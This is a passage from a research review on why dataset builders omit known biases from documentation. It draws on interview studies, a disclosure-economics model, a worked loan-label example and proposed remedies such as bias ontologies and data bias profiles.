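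Much of what people know about a dataset never gets written down. One data scientist complained to Heger and colleagues that most people only glance at the team's wiki and then set up a meeting to ask questions. Several others thought the code was the best documentation, and one called it "the source of truth". Code can show which rows somebody deleted, but seldom why, or who the people in those rows were. Another participant said that when a team member leaves, "that whole knowledge goes away".

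Muller and Strohmayer (2022) argue in *Forgetting Practices in the Data Sciences* that the ordinary steps of preparing data encourage this kind of forgetting. For example, one worker fills in missing values with estimates, and the next cannot tell the estimates from the original values. The second worker then removes records with extreme values, perhaps judging by income or home ownership. This could remove most of the disabled people or people of colour in the data, and the finished dataset would contain no trace of the people removed.

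Both workers may have been unaware of any fairness problem. The first knew that some values were guesses, and the second knew that some records were missing. If they had written this down, a later user could have checked which groups had lost the most records. Documentation can therefore fail even when nobody knows of a bias, because the builders leave out ordinary facts that would have helped someone else find it.

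The same can happen when builders calculate new variables. Muller and Strohmayer give the example of a variable for the percentage of adult life a person has spent working. The builder must decide whether to subtract weeks spent in education. Subtracting them assumes that students do not have jobs, which is truer of wealthy students than of poor ones. The builder knows the formula but may not notice the assumption, and a user who sees only a column of percentages cannot discover it.

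Muller and Strohmayer suggest that some of this forgetting is convenient, because workers at each stage prefer not to know about the complications of the one before, and people can make strong claims for a model only if they forget weak points in its data. If so, some builders are unaware of problems because they chose not to ask about them. However, the essay is conceptual and does not measure how common this behaviour is. Its best quantitative support is an analysis that found relatively few explanations in a million Jupyter notebooks, files in which programmers can put text next to their code.

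Users can also miss a limitation that the builders disclosed. For *Right the Docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) interviewed 13 people who worked with voice data or something similar. One had used a very popular dataset for some time before listening to the recordings and realising that all the voices were North American. The builders had chosen those voices deliberately and said so in their paper, but this user had not looked there.

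Reid and Williams also examined the documentation of nine voice datasets, checking websites, papers and files against one another. Eight had information on the speakers' gender, two on accent, and one each on nationality and age. Some builders of voice data must know these details in advance, because one interviewee described working from a specification that set the percentages of different accents or genders. However, nothing links that specification to any of the nine datasets. The documentation for seven of them clearly omits accent, but the builders may never have had that information.

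### Datasets that nobody examined

Much of the missing documentation may be due to nobody checking for problems. A data scientist told Holstein and colleagues that the team gave no real thought to which data it should take in: "If it is available to us, we ingest it." Most interviewees had no process for collecting balanced or representative data. Despite running user studies, teams often discovered serious issues only after releasing a product, and 51% of survey respondents rated this description as at least very accurate for them. One software engineer said you find out "if someone raises hell online".

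To look for a bias, a team also has to think of the group it might affect. A technical director pointed out that people tend to start with ethnicity and gender, but that whether the writer is a native speaker may matter more for a program that assesses writing. A developer on an image captioning team recalled complaints that the system misidentified major celebrities from some countries. Adding pictures was harder than it sounded because nobody on the team knew what all of those celebrities looked like. Users had told the builders about the problem, but the builders still could not have described it in detail.

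Even a team that knows which group to check may lack the data to do so. Companies that serve American schools often cannot collect pupils' race or gender because privacy law and school or district policies prohibit it. Figures for a whole school are a poor substitute because, as one data scientist noted, a product might be used only by gifted pupils, or only by those in remedial classes, and the team might have no way to find out.

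Another team, working on automated hiring, built a tool that guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names and the approximate location of their computers. The tool was "buggy", and the team decided not to use it. Interviewees worried more generally that such guesses would introduce their own biases, and that they would then have to audit the auditing tool. Several would have preferred to collect the information directly, but expected to have a hard time persuading others that the benefits outweighed the risk of a leak.

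Builders may also remove a protected attribute to improve fairness. One engineer told Boufaied and colleagues that the team had removed attributes such as city and gender and found the model fairer without them. If a team deletes those columns from the dataset as well as from the model, later users can no longer compare results for men and women, while proxies for gender may remain. The team would have examined the problem and, with good intentions, made it harder for others to examine. If the team documented what it had removed, users would at least know what to look for.

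The people in the data may have good reasons to want such gaps. Muller and Strohmayer describe Afghans who, after the Taliban took power, burned or hid papers that tied them to the United States, because records that proved who they were could also put them in danger. A builder who leaves ethnicity out of a dataset of refugees may be protecting them. The documentation could still say that ethnicity is missing and why, without revealing anything about an individual.

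Outsiders sometimes examine a dataset long after its release. In 2021, Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus, a large collection of self-published books that Google had used to help train BERT, an influential language model. They found thousands of duplicate books and signs that the collection might represent some religions more than others. Reid and Williams note that Bandy and Vincent related missing documentation to technical debt, the programmers' term for work that a team puts off and somebody has to do later. A retrospective datasheet can show that a problem was there to find, but not whether the original builders had noticed it.

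The interviews support the explanation that teams had not looked for problems more than the explanation that they were hiding them, at least before release. But the two explanations overlap more than they seem to. In the 2019 survey, four in five respondents whose teams had found no fairness issue suspected that there might be one. Such a team cannot report a measured bias, but it knows that it has not checked and could document that.

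Builders can learn about a problem they never examined after the dataset is released, when a customer complains or an outsider publishes figures. In many cases they can still edit the documentation, so leaving the problem out may be harder to excuse than it was at release. A researcher who asks only what builders knew at release will miss this.

### Records of what a builder knew

Proving that builders left out a known problem requires a dated record showing that they knew about it and a later version of the documentation that does not mention it. The interview studies cannot supply this evidence because the researchers kept participants anonymous and in most cases did not identify their datasets. Fewer people would have talked without a promise of anonymity. Even with it, many of those Holstein and colleagues approached declined, often because they feared their company's name would reach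 the press.

The Boston Housing data meets the test, with some reservations. After the 2017 mailing-list argument over the variable B, scikit-learn's maintainers released versions 0.22 and 0.23, and the documentation still had no warning. But they were redistributing data that others had collected, and they do not seem to have thought they were concealing a defect.

One case shows that dataset builders can leave out problems they know about, but not how often they do. It also comes from an open-source project with a public archive, which makes it a poor guide to companies, where the evidence would be in internal tickets, specifications and test results. Outsiders could rarely prove that a company had done the same, even if the practice were routine, so a shortage of proven cases would not show that most builders are unaware of the problems in their data.

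A direct test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could ask builders in confidence to list every bias they know of in a dataset, before showing them any form, and then compare the list with the published documentation. Heger and colleagues had suitable participants and the completed datasheets, and lacked only the lists. If builders produced long lists and short documentation, the main task would be getting them to write down what they know. If the lists were short too, and outsiders found problems in the same data, a better form would do little good until somebody got the builders to look for problems.

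## What do dataset builders gain or lose by recording a problem?

Recording a known problem takes work now, and most of the benefit goes to people the builder may never meet. Practitioners often give this as a reason for thin documentation. But good records can also save builders time and protect them from blame.

Most of the evidence concerns what builders believe will happen to them. Researchers have counted downloads and found that well-documented datasets get more of them, but the evidence that recording a bias holds back a career or gets a paper rejected comes from interviews. The people interviewed were mostly talking about documentation or fairness work as a whole, which can take far more effort than writing down one problem the builder already knows about.

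### Time

Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed 24 practitioners who worked on documenting data, models or systems at AI platform companies, large technology corporations and consulting firms. Many found documentation tedious. One data scientist had to write new code to answer each question about the data, and go through several people to learn one thing about a variable.

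A startup founder called documentation a "luxury". A chief technology officer could not justify hiring a risk manager, because the board would prefer another data scientist or more product features. Some clients told the firms they hired not to prioritise documentation.

Fairness work competes with other tasks for practitioners' time. The practitioners whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed often gave fairness a lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) describe a machine learning engineer who used spare time to write material to teach teammates about fairness.

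Time pressure can also leave a known problem in the data. *The social construction of datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) draws on interviews with 18 people who had built widely cited datasets, mostly at universities and nonprofit organisations. One interviewee had worked on IKEA Assembly, a collection of videos of people assembling furniture. The team had wanted a balance of men and women, but the finished dataset had too many men because the team was short of time and money and did not want to throw out recordings it already had.

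Recruiting more women would have cost money, but writing a sentence to say that most of the participants were men would have taken almost no time or money. Orr and Crawford don't report whether the team wrote one. Lack of time is therefore a good explanation for why builders don't fix or measure problems, but a weaker one for why they leave out problems they already know about, unless they feel obliged to measure them properly first.

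Measuring a problem properly can be expensive. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. One had trouble finding medical experts to label radiology images, even when offering $75 or $100 an hour. A team that suspects its labels are less accurate for women might need similar experts to check. It could publish the suspicion without confirming it, but some builders may feel that this looks careless.

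Documentation can also save time. An engineer told Chang and Custis that looking back at earlier work "saves us a lot of time", and others said documentation made it easier to train new colleagues and trace errors. These people may have been more favourable to documentation than most, since it was part of their job. Even so, one of them, who led documentation efforts at a large company, thought practitioners themselves got very little benefit from it because they already knew the information.

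*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) has the best examples of time lost and saved. It reports interviews with 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were applying AI in areas such as health care and conservation. Eleven of them (20.8%) had run into trouble because of poor documentation between organisations. One robotics project lost four months of medical data after collaborators changed the data's format without understanding the context. By contrast, a team collecting data in a Nordic ocean had taken such thorough field notes that a record of when someone had lunch helped it diagnose a fault and save a large part of the dataset.

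Neither example involved a fairness problem. A wrong format may break the team's own software, which gives the team a reason to keep good notes. But a model trained on a dataset with too few older women may still score well on the team's tests and fail only for somebody else's users. Documenting bias is therefore less likely to save the builder's own time.

### Career rewards

Practitioners told Sambasivan and colleagues that models brought prestige. A paper about a new model could attract citations and help its author get a job or a research residency, while improvements to data were hard to track and rarely rewarded. One person working on health care in India said, "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work."

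Three years later, Zhao and colleagues heard much the same from people who had chosen to build fairer datasets. One called data "kind of a second-class citizen" in machine learning research. Another complained that the field did not value datasets as contributions, although some major conferences had introduced separate tracks for them.

Dataset builders' publications also suggest that data work has low status. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021) examined 114 publications that introduced computer vision datasets and concluded that their authors valued model work at the expense of data work, and efficiency at the expense of care. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on what people say about their employers. However, it covers only the values that authors express and does not show whether careful documentation helps or harms their careers.

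Inside companies, some of the engineers and developers whom Chang and Custis interviewed preferred technical projects because documentation did not affect their performance evaluation or promotion. A data scientist told Heger and colleagues, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." Deng and colleagues studied 23 practitioners from 17 companies who had worked on fairness with people in other roles, and found that much of this work was invisible to their organisations. Some added fairness questions to the privacy assessments their companies already required, but worried that this might compromise the fairness work.

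People who collect data in the field may have even less to gain. A startup founder in India described a community health worker who earned 3,000 rupees a month regardless of how well they recorded the data. The worker had once done everything asked of them but lost motivation because their pay did not rise. Such a worker might know which families were never at home when the survey team called, and have no reason to tell the people building the dataset.

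Low rewards explain why documentation is thin better than they explain why it leaves out bias in particular. The people who wrote the most popular dataset cards on Hugging Face described the data at length but wrote very little about bias. If low rewards were the whole explanation, they would have described the data briefly too. They may not have looked for bias, or they may have expected that admitting it would count against them.

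### Getting a paper accepted

Academic builders may worry that reviewers will hold disclosed problems against them. Zamir, a dataset creator interviewed by Orr and Crawford, had worked on the vision datasets Taskonomy and UCF101. Zamir thought papers that were open about their limitations would "get rejected more often", because reviewers would "copy-paste" those limitations into their reviews.

If that is true, disclosing a known bias is particularly risky. A reviewer with little time may not notice that a dataset of street scenes contains almost no pictures from Africa. If the authors mention it, the reviewer can object to it, and the authors may not be able to afford to collect the pictures needed to answer the objection.

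But this is one experienced builder's account of how reviewers behave, and Orr and Crawford did not compare acceptance rates. More than half of the NeurIPS dataset papers that Giner-Miguelez and colleagues examined raised a social concern, so raising one did not rule out publication there. Because their sample contained only published papers, it cannot show how many such papers the conference rejected. A fair test would be to send reviewers two versions of the same paper, one with a paragraph on a known bias and one without, and compare the scores.

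Zhao and colleagues describe a related difficulty with disagreement among labellers. Suppose a team asks people of different ages and backgrounds whether a joke is offensive. The labellers may disagree for good reasons, and a builder who wants to preserve their views would report low agreement, which a reviewer may take as a sign of poor data. The builder could avoid this criticism by choosing labellers who think alike, but that would hide the disagreement from later users too.

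Builders who don't mention bias can also get credit for a check that nobody made, because others may assume that a published dataset has already been vetted. TweetEval, a collection of tests for models that classify tweets, relied largely on datasets that others had already published. One of its creators told Orr and Crawford that for this reason "we didn't even check for these kinds of biases". Another interviewee, Wang, who had worked on the language benchmarks GLUE and SuperGLUE, said that highly cited benchmarks were "implicitly community vetted". But reviewers may never have looked for bias, and researchers may cite a benchmark mainly because everyone else does.

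### Reuse and sales

Datasets with a non-empty documentation card accounted for nearly all downloads on Hugging Face in early 2023. Downloads are the best measured of the possible rewards for documentation, but this correlation doesn't show that cards cause them. A good card may attract users, or builders may improve a card once thousands of people are using the dataset and asking questions about it. Large institutions may also have both well-known datasets and staff to document them.

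Even if cards attract users, the download figures don't show that warnings about bias do, because a card with a clear description and an empty section on bias still counts as non-empty. Builders might reasonably conclude that they should explain how to load the data and leave out any problems with bias.

Some practitioners think candour is good for business. A product manager told Chang and Custis that "transparency builds trust", and an engineer said that customers who understood how a model worked could use it more efficiently. Others are less sure. When *Trustworthy AI in practice* (2024) asked practitioners why their teams cared about making AI trustworthy, they disagreed most over whether it was to retain users or avoid losing business. The study also found that practitioners addressed fairness less than any other principle. They addressed privacy most, which the study attributes to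 the laws that require it.

Builders have little commercial reason to mention fairness when their customers don't ask about it. One of Zhao and colleagues' interviewees described clients who did not care how well a model worked for heavily under-resourced groups. The clients thought 99% of customers would be fine, so they saw no reason to worry about "that last 1%". Such clients may see a note on who makes up the 1% as an unnecessary complication.

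Builders of public datasets may hear more complaints about size. Orr and Crawford report that creators of even the largest collections were told their data was "not big enough, or not complete enough". A builder interviewed by Zhao and colleagues doubted that people would openly train models on fairer datasets unless those were very large. Another said that most public datasets go unused. Many builders may therefore worry more about finding users than about warning them.

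Builders also struggle to find out whether a warning has helped. People who download a dataset seldom have to explain what they will do with it. Citations are a poor substitute because, as one interviewee pointed out, papers that use the data are difficult to distinguish from papers that use only the idea behind it. Someone who reads a warning about accents and then avoids a bad mistake or chooses another dataset may never tell the builder.

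### Why silence can pay

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an economic argument that sellers should reveal faults even when no law requires it. The argument works if buyers assume the worst about any seller who stays silent.

Suppose a dataset is equally likely to be worth 100, 60 or 20 to its users, depending on how serious its fairness problems are. The builder knows the value and can either prove it or say nothing, but cannot lie. If every builder stayed silent, users would value each dataset at the average, 60, so a builder whose dataset was worth 100 would disclose. Users would then assume that any silent builder's dataset was worth 60 or 20 and value it at 40, so a builder whose dataset was worth 60 would disclose too. Users would then value any remaining undisclosed dataset at 20, and its builder would gain nothing by staying silent.

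In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that this reasoning can fail when buyers cannot tell whether the seller has any information. Suppose now that each builder has checked the dataset with probability one half, and that those who have not checked cannot prove it. Half of all builders have nothing to report, and their datasets are worth 60 on average. Another sixth have checked and found a value of 20. If both groups stay silent, users value a silent builder's dataset at:

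(1/2 × 60 + 1/6 × 20) ÷ (1/2 + 1/6) = 50

Suppose users value a dataset at 50 when its builder discloses nothing. A builder who has found that a dataset is worth 60 will disclose this, but one who has found that it is worth only 20 does better by staying silent. Among builders who have checked, only the one with the worst dataset stays silent, and users cannot distinguish that builder from the many who never checked.

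This example illustrates a mechanism and is not a finding about data scientists. Many of them give their data away, so for them "value" would have to mean citations, reputation or further funding. Still, the mechanism explains how a known problem can stay hidden even when users are sensible and nobody lies.

Builders gain less by staying silent when checking is more common. If nine builders in ten had checked, users would value a silent builder's dataset at only 30, and a builder who hid a value of 20 would gain 10 instead of 30. In practice, users have good reason to think that a silent builder may not have checked. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), an interview study of industry professionals, found that testing for bias was typically informal and depended on somebody's personal interest. A dataset's size can also make it believable that its builder doesn't know about a problem. One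 of the creators of C4, a large collection of web text, told Orr and Crawford that at some point a dataset becomes "too large to audit", especially by hand.

Fewer builders disclose problems when disclosure takes work. If proving and writing up the result takes work equivalent to 15, a builder with a dataset worth 60 would keep only 45 after disclosing. That builder would also stay silent, and users would then value a silent builder's dataset at 52. A moderate problem would go unrecorded along with the serious ones, though its builder would have disclosed it if doing so had taken no work.

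In the original version of the example, a builder who checks gets 70 on average, either by disclosing a value of 100 or 60 or by staying silent and getting 50. A builder who doesn't check gets 50, so checking is worthwhile unless it costs more than 20. Builders who don't check may face higher costs, or they may doubt that users would value a dataset more for having fewer fairness problems.

The example also assumes that users draw the right conclusion when a builder reports nothing, and the TweetEval team's reliance on earlier publication suggests that some do not. If users took publication as proof of quality and valued a dataset at 70 whenever its builder reported nothing, a builder who had found their own dataset to be worth 60 would have a reason to stay silent, even if disclosure took no effort.

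### Lawyers and communications staff

A company may fear that a written warning will become evidence against it. Suppose a hospital sues a dataset's supplier because a model trained on the data misses heart disease in women. A dated note that the data contained few women would show that the supplier knew, and without it the hospital would need other proof. But if the supplier had published the note, it could reply that it had warned the hospital. An old email revealing the same knowledge would look much worse than a published warning. Fear of liability could therefore favour either silence or disclosure, depending on who would sue and whether the warning had reached them.

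There is good evidence that lawyers shape datasets, but little evidence that they remove warnings about bias. Creators at private companies told Orr and Crawford that corporate lawyers dictated the final form of a dataset based on the risk of liability, though they rarely assessed its specifics. Some creators could publish only links to images. A former Google employee who worked on C4 said the legal department would not let the team release the dataset, only instructions for recreating it.

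The legal risks that Zhao and colleagues describe are breaches of privacy, labour and data ownership laws, not liability for bias. One of their interviewees learned that releasing a clinical dataset would conflict with French privacy law, and another consulted an intellectual property lawyer about what the team could store. Such legal concerns can keep a whole dataset private or take up the time available for documenting it. But these cases do not show that anyone left a known bias out of the documentation for fear of a lawsuit.

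The clearest evidence of pressure over wording concerns research papers at one company. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Dave and Dastin, 2020) reported, based on internal communications and interviews, that Google had introduced a review of papers on "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race or gender. An internal webpage also listed the study of Google services for biases as a sensitive topic. In at least three cases, the company asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

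*Google channels Big Tobacco with dystopian research censorship* (The Next Web, 2021) relays a Business Insider interview in which a researcher complained that lawyers were going through papers and crossing out references to "fairness" and "bias". This is second-hand testimony in a fiercely critical article, so it deserves less weight than the Reuters investigation, which drew on internal documents.

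Both reports are about papers from several years ago, and neither mentions dataset documentation. Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the year before the Reuters report, so the review had not stopped them from writing about the subject. But an employee who has seen lawyers object to a word in a paper may well avoid it in a dataset card. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because no lawyer would need to edit the card.

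Marketing may have a similar effect. Some of Zhao and colleagues' interviewees accused companies of promoting fairness for publicity without changing how they worked. A company that advertises its responsible AI has reason to publish documentation, but also to make it flattering. It might produce a long datasheet that covers licences and privacy in detail but includes only a general sentence about bias.

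### Protection from blame

Documentation can protect the person who writes it, as one software engineer told Heger and colleagues. If a manager releases a dataset despite a written warning, the engineer can show who knew about the problem and who made the decision. But neither Heger and colleagues nor Chang and Custis measured whether people who document problems receive less blame.

The protection matters only to builders who expect blame, and many seem not to. Nine people worked on T5, the language model for which Google built C4, and one of them told Orr and Crawford that "none of us was the dataset person". Other creators thought their legal departments or the users were responsible. A creator of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, said that users had to decide whether their use was legal where they lived, and that the project had no practical way to enforce its terms.

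Users can avoid a dataset's faults more easily if the builder has described them, even if it is reasonable to hold users responsible for what they do with the data. A builder who tells users to check whether a dataset suits their purpose, but leaves out a known shortage of older speakers, makes them responsible for a problem without telling them about it. Builders who expect users to take the blame should therefore want to record problems, but the interviews suggest that they often consider the matter settled once the dataset is public.

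Some builders protect themselves by avoiding decisions they would have to defend. The C4 team filtered out pornography with an unedited public list of obscene words. One of the creators explained that editing the list would have meant "putting our own beliefs" into it. Orr and Crawford note that the filter removed a disproportionate amount of material by and for minority groups, including health information for LGBTQI+ people. The same creator later called the method "very poor and boneheaded" for the purpose. Using somebody else's list made the choice look neutral, but choosing it was still a decision, and users of the data needed to know its effects.

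Employees can protect themselves from blame by reporting a problem internally, without publishing it. Suppose an engineer finds that a speech dataset contains few people over 70 and emails the manager about it. If the product later fails for older customers, the email will protect the engineer just as well as a public warning would have, with less risk of upsetting the communications department. But people outside the company who download the dataset will still not know about the problem.

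## Why is bias hard to put into words?

A dataset builder willing to record a problem still has to describe it. Many forms ask about "bias", but the people who answer and the people who read the answers may mean different things by the word.

"Bias" means different things to people in different fields. If someone says a bank's records of past loans are biased, a statistician will probably think of systematic error, which pushes results the same way every time instead of averaging out. A survey researcher may think of a skewed sample, such as one with hardly any rural applicants. Someone who works on language may think of a harmful stereotype, perhaps in loan officers' notes that describe women as careless with money. A lawyer may think of unlawful discrimination. The records could have any one of these faults without the others.

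In the United States, the legal meaning of bias covers both treating someone worse because of a protected attribute and neutral policies that disproportionately harm a protected group, according to *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a guide from NIST, the US standards agency. An article in Judicature, a legal journal, points out that bias can mean anything from a tendency to blatant unfairness, and that some bias in an AI system is useful. An engineer might write that a dataset is "biased towards recent customers" as a neutral description, and the company's lawyer might read it as an admission.

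*What Do AI/ML Practitioners Think About AI/ML Bias?* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2024) reports that practitioners understand "bias" differently from technology companies and researchers. Combatting Bias, a Dutch research project that interviewed dataset creators, stopped looking for a single definition. It treats the word as shorthand for a set of connected concerns, including inequality, power and whose voices are missing.

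### How researchers have used the word

Specialists also struggle to put bias into words. For *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on "bias" in systems that process written language, all those they knew of from before May 2020. They recorded each paper's reasons for treating bias as a problem and its proposed solutions. The reasons were vague or missing in 16% of the papers. In 32%, the reasons showed no apparent ethical concern and were often about the system's performance instead.

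"Racial bias" meant different things in different papers. In some, it meant that a system associated African American names with unpleasant words, and in others that a system for detecting abuse rated tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first is about how a system represents people, and the second is about how it treats them when they write. If a builder warns only that a collection of tweets "may contain racial bias", a user cannot tell which of these to test for.

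Thirty papers gave unfair allocation of things like jobs or credit as a reason for their work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues recommend that authors state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and a dataset builder who can do this hardly needs the term "bias". *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) makes a similar recommendation, that researchers who write a data statement define the type of bias they are concerned with.

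### A loan dataset with 100 wrong labels

Suppose a bank's dataset covers 1,000 men and 1,000 women who applied for loans, and 500 of each could repay. Loan officers marked 500 men but only 400 women as good risks, and everyone they marked as a good risk could repay. The other 100 women who could repay therefore have the wrong label. The dataset's builder knows this from a later check of the applicants' repayment records with other lenders, which are not in the dataset.

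The builder could call this historical bias, because the bank has a record of underrating women, or could equally call it label bias.

The 100 wrong labels are all for women, and they affect one in five of the women who could repay. A builder with a statistical background might call this measurement error and report that 5% of the 2,000 labels are wrong. That figure is correct, but a user would probably assume that the errors were spread evenly.

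The builder might also leave the problem out of the documentation. If the column is supposed to record what the officers decided, it does so perfectly, so there is no error to report. Similarly, scikit-learn's maintainers gave an accurate formula for the variable B in the Boston data but no warning. A builder who thinks of bias only as a skewed sample could even write, truthfully, that the data is "balanced by sex".

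Legal tests would not settle the matter either. Under US hiring guidelines, regulators generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. The officers approved 40% of women and 50% of men, a ratio of exactly four-fifths, so a lender that applied this rule to loans would just pass. But with 1,000 people in each group, the gap would be statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one this large less than once in 10,000 times. According to Schwartz and colleagues, US federal appeals courts disagree on whether a plaintiff must show that a disparity is practically as well as statistically significant.

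### Three schemes for sorting biases

Several researchers have tried to replace the single word with a set of categories. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, call bias a "heavily overloaded term" and divide it by the stage of development at which it arises. Three of their seven types concern the making of a dataset:

- Historical bias can arise even if the data records the world perfectly, because the world itself is unfair.
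- Representation bias arises when the data has too little of some group for a model to work well on it.
- Measurement bias arises when a variable is a poor stand-in for what it is meant to represent, or a worse one for some groups than for others.

The other four come from using one model for groups that need different ones, from training choices, from unsuitable test data, and from using a model in a way its developers did not plan for.

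In this scheme, the type of bias in the loan labels depends on what the column is meant to measure. If "good risk" means ability to repay, the officers' marks show measurement bias. If it means the officers' decisions, the marks are accurate and any unfairness is historical bias. The dataset's builder may be unable to say which applies, because a later user decides what to predict with the data.

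Schwartz and colleagues sort biases by source. Systemic bias comes from the rules and habits of institutions, human bias from errors in people's thinking, and statistical or computational bias from things like unrepresentative samples and faulty processing. They list about 50 types under these headings. The bias in the loan labels could be systemic if the bank's rules disadvantaged women, human if the officers were prejudiced, or statistical because the list puts measurement bias in that category. Some types are also hard to tell apart, and their glossary defines "concept drift" and "emergent bias" in identical words.

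Ntoutsi and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Suresh and Guttag, distinguish problems of data generation, data collection and institutional bias. The officers' marks would fit under data generation or institutional bias.

Suresh and Guttag accept that their categories overlap, but they keep them apart because different kinds of bias need different fixes. They describe a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women because it was trained on too few such cases. Adding more women's records helps. A colleague tries the same fix on a model that underrates women who apply for jobs as lab technicians. It makes no difference, because the labels are ratings by people who underrate women, and the ratings in the new records are biased in the same way.

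The loan dataset is like the second case. Someone who reads only that it is "biased against women" might add thousands more applications from women, all marked by the same officers, without reducing the bias.

### An entry for the loan dataset

A dataset user would need something like this:

> The "good risk" column records loan officers' judgements, not whether people repaid. In a later check, we found that 500 of the 1,000 men and 500 of the 1,000 women could repay. Officers marked all 500 of those men as good risks, but only 400 of those women. We found nobody marked as a good risk who could not repay, and we do not know why the officers underrated the other 100 women. A model trained on this column will probably reject too many women who could repay. Testing it on other rows of this dataset will not reveal the problem, because they have the same errors. More data marked in the same way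 will not fix it. The column is suitable for studying how the officers decided, but not for making lending decisions unless the labels can be corrected.

The builder wrote the entry without using the word "bias" or having to pick a category. Difficulty with vocabulary therefore explains vague warnings better than missing ones, at least when the builder can already see that a group is at a disadvantage. The difficulty may matter more for builders who know the facts but regard the column as an accurate record, because the word "bias" doesn't make clear that it covers a true record of unfair decisions.

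A general question also makes it harder to know how much to write. Some practitioners who tried out a datasheet found its question on unfair treatment too broad. A more specific question, such as "How was each label produced, and for whom is it more often wrong?", would be easier to answer.

### Can practitioners apply the definitions?

*Practitioners and Bias in Machine Learning* (Cinca, Costanza and Musolesi, 2025) used a take-home task, exercises and interviews to study 22 practitioners with limited experience of bias. The participants struggled to apply definitions of fairness in practice and to choose a measure of bias that suited the context. They relied more on their personal perspectives than on measurements. Techniques for reducing bias helped them identify biases in two datasets, but they could not remove those biases completely. The participants blamed this on models that reduce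 complex processes to a few variables.

If people choose measures partly by personal judgement, two builders could examine the same dataset and honestly report different biases. This is an inference, because the study was about finding and reducing bias, not documenting it. More experienced people might also agree more often.

Cinca and colleagues suggest tools that prompt practitioners to think about the assumptions behind their data. They also suggest a combined score for accuracy and bias based on the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either part is low. If a model scored 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for fairness, the ordinary average would be 0.6 but the harmonic mean only 0.45. Such a score could stop a developer from ignoring fairness, but a user who read it in the documentation would not learn which group was at a disadvantage.

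### A shared vocabulary

A common vocabulary is one remedy if builders use different words for the same problem. *Towards an Ontology-Driven Approach to Document Bias* (Russo and Vidal, 2025) presents one called Doc-BiasO. It is an ontology (a set of concepts and the relationships between them that software can process) with 390 classes, 72 kinds of relationship and 243 instances, and it reuses parts of earlier vocabularies for machine learning.

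In one example, representation bias is a type of bias, and a relationship named "has bias measure" connects it to measures, such as how well the data covers different groups. A measure specifies the group that may be affected, the attributes that may contribute, a method for comparing groups and a threshold for deciding that bias is present.

For the loan dataset, a builder could record label bias, name women as the affected group and attach the comparison of 400 with 500. Software could then find the entry along with similar ones from other banks, even if their builders had written about "unfair marking" or "officer error". It couldn't do this with plain prose alone. The plain entry would still be needed to explain that the column records officers' opinions, which a category and a number don't show.

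The builder also has to choose the category, and Doc-BiasO draws its concepts from the same literature, in which the loan labels could fit several categories. Russo and Vidal acknowledge that an ontology's usefulness depends on how far people agree on it and adopt it, and that not all biases can be measured. They use an existing benchmark, among other things, to demonstrate what the vocabulary can describe, but this doesn't show whether builders would record more with it.

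Combatting Bias is developing a vocabulary with less emphasis on measurement. Each concept comes with a definition, the stages of a dataset's life where it matters, and questions for the builder. One question under *Methodology (including Algorithms)*, for example, is how missing or unbalanced data within categories might affect computational analysis. A historian with a collection of colonial letters could probably answer this question more easily than fill in a threshold.

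### Data bias profiles

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more quantitative remedy: including a data bias profile in the documentation. The profile is a short set of measurements, covering three biases, that a builder can calculate from the dataset itself.

One measure of underrepresentation is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. In the loan dataset, this gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The measure doesn't account for the wider population, so a dataset that is 89% White scores 0.78 even if the population is also 89% White. One suggestion is that users judge the result against the population they have in mind.

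Ceccon and colleagues measure the combined strength of the proxies in a dataset by training a model to predict the protected attribute from the other columns. Their measure, sAUC, is the probability that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the model can separate the two groups perfectly using the other columns.

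Label bias is the hardest to measure. If some women who could repay have the label "bad risk", they will look much like other women with the label "good risk", and a model will find it hard to separate the two. Ceccon and colleagues therefore train a model on the labels and calculate what they call the separation difference:

SD = ½ [(MM − WW) + (MW − WM)]

MW is the probability that the model scores a random man labelled good higher than a random woman labelled bad. The first letter of each pair gives the group of the person labelled good, and the second gives the group of the person labelled bad. A positive SD means the model separates good risks from bad more easily when the good risks are men.

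To find out which biases do the most harm, researchers took seven datasets and deliberately added bias to the training data, leaving the test data unchanged. They either removed members of the disadvantaged group or changed some of their favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They then compared how often the model correctly identified people with a favourable label in each group. A gap of 0.21 between men and women means that this rate was 21 percentage points higher for men.

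The table shows the average gap over ten runs and the strength of the proxies in the original data.

| Dataset and attribute | No added bias | Group removed | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed | sAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult (income), marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Compas (reoffending), race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
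| Crime (local crime rates), race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
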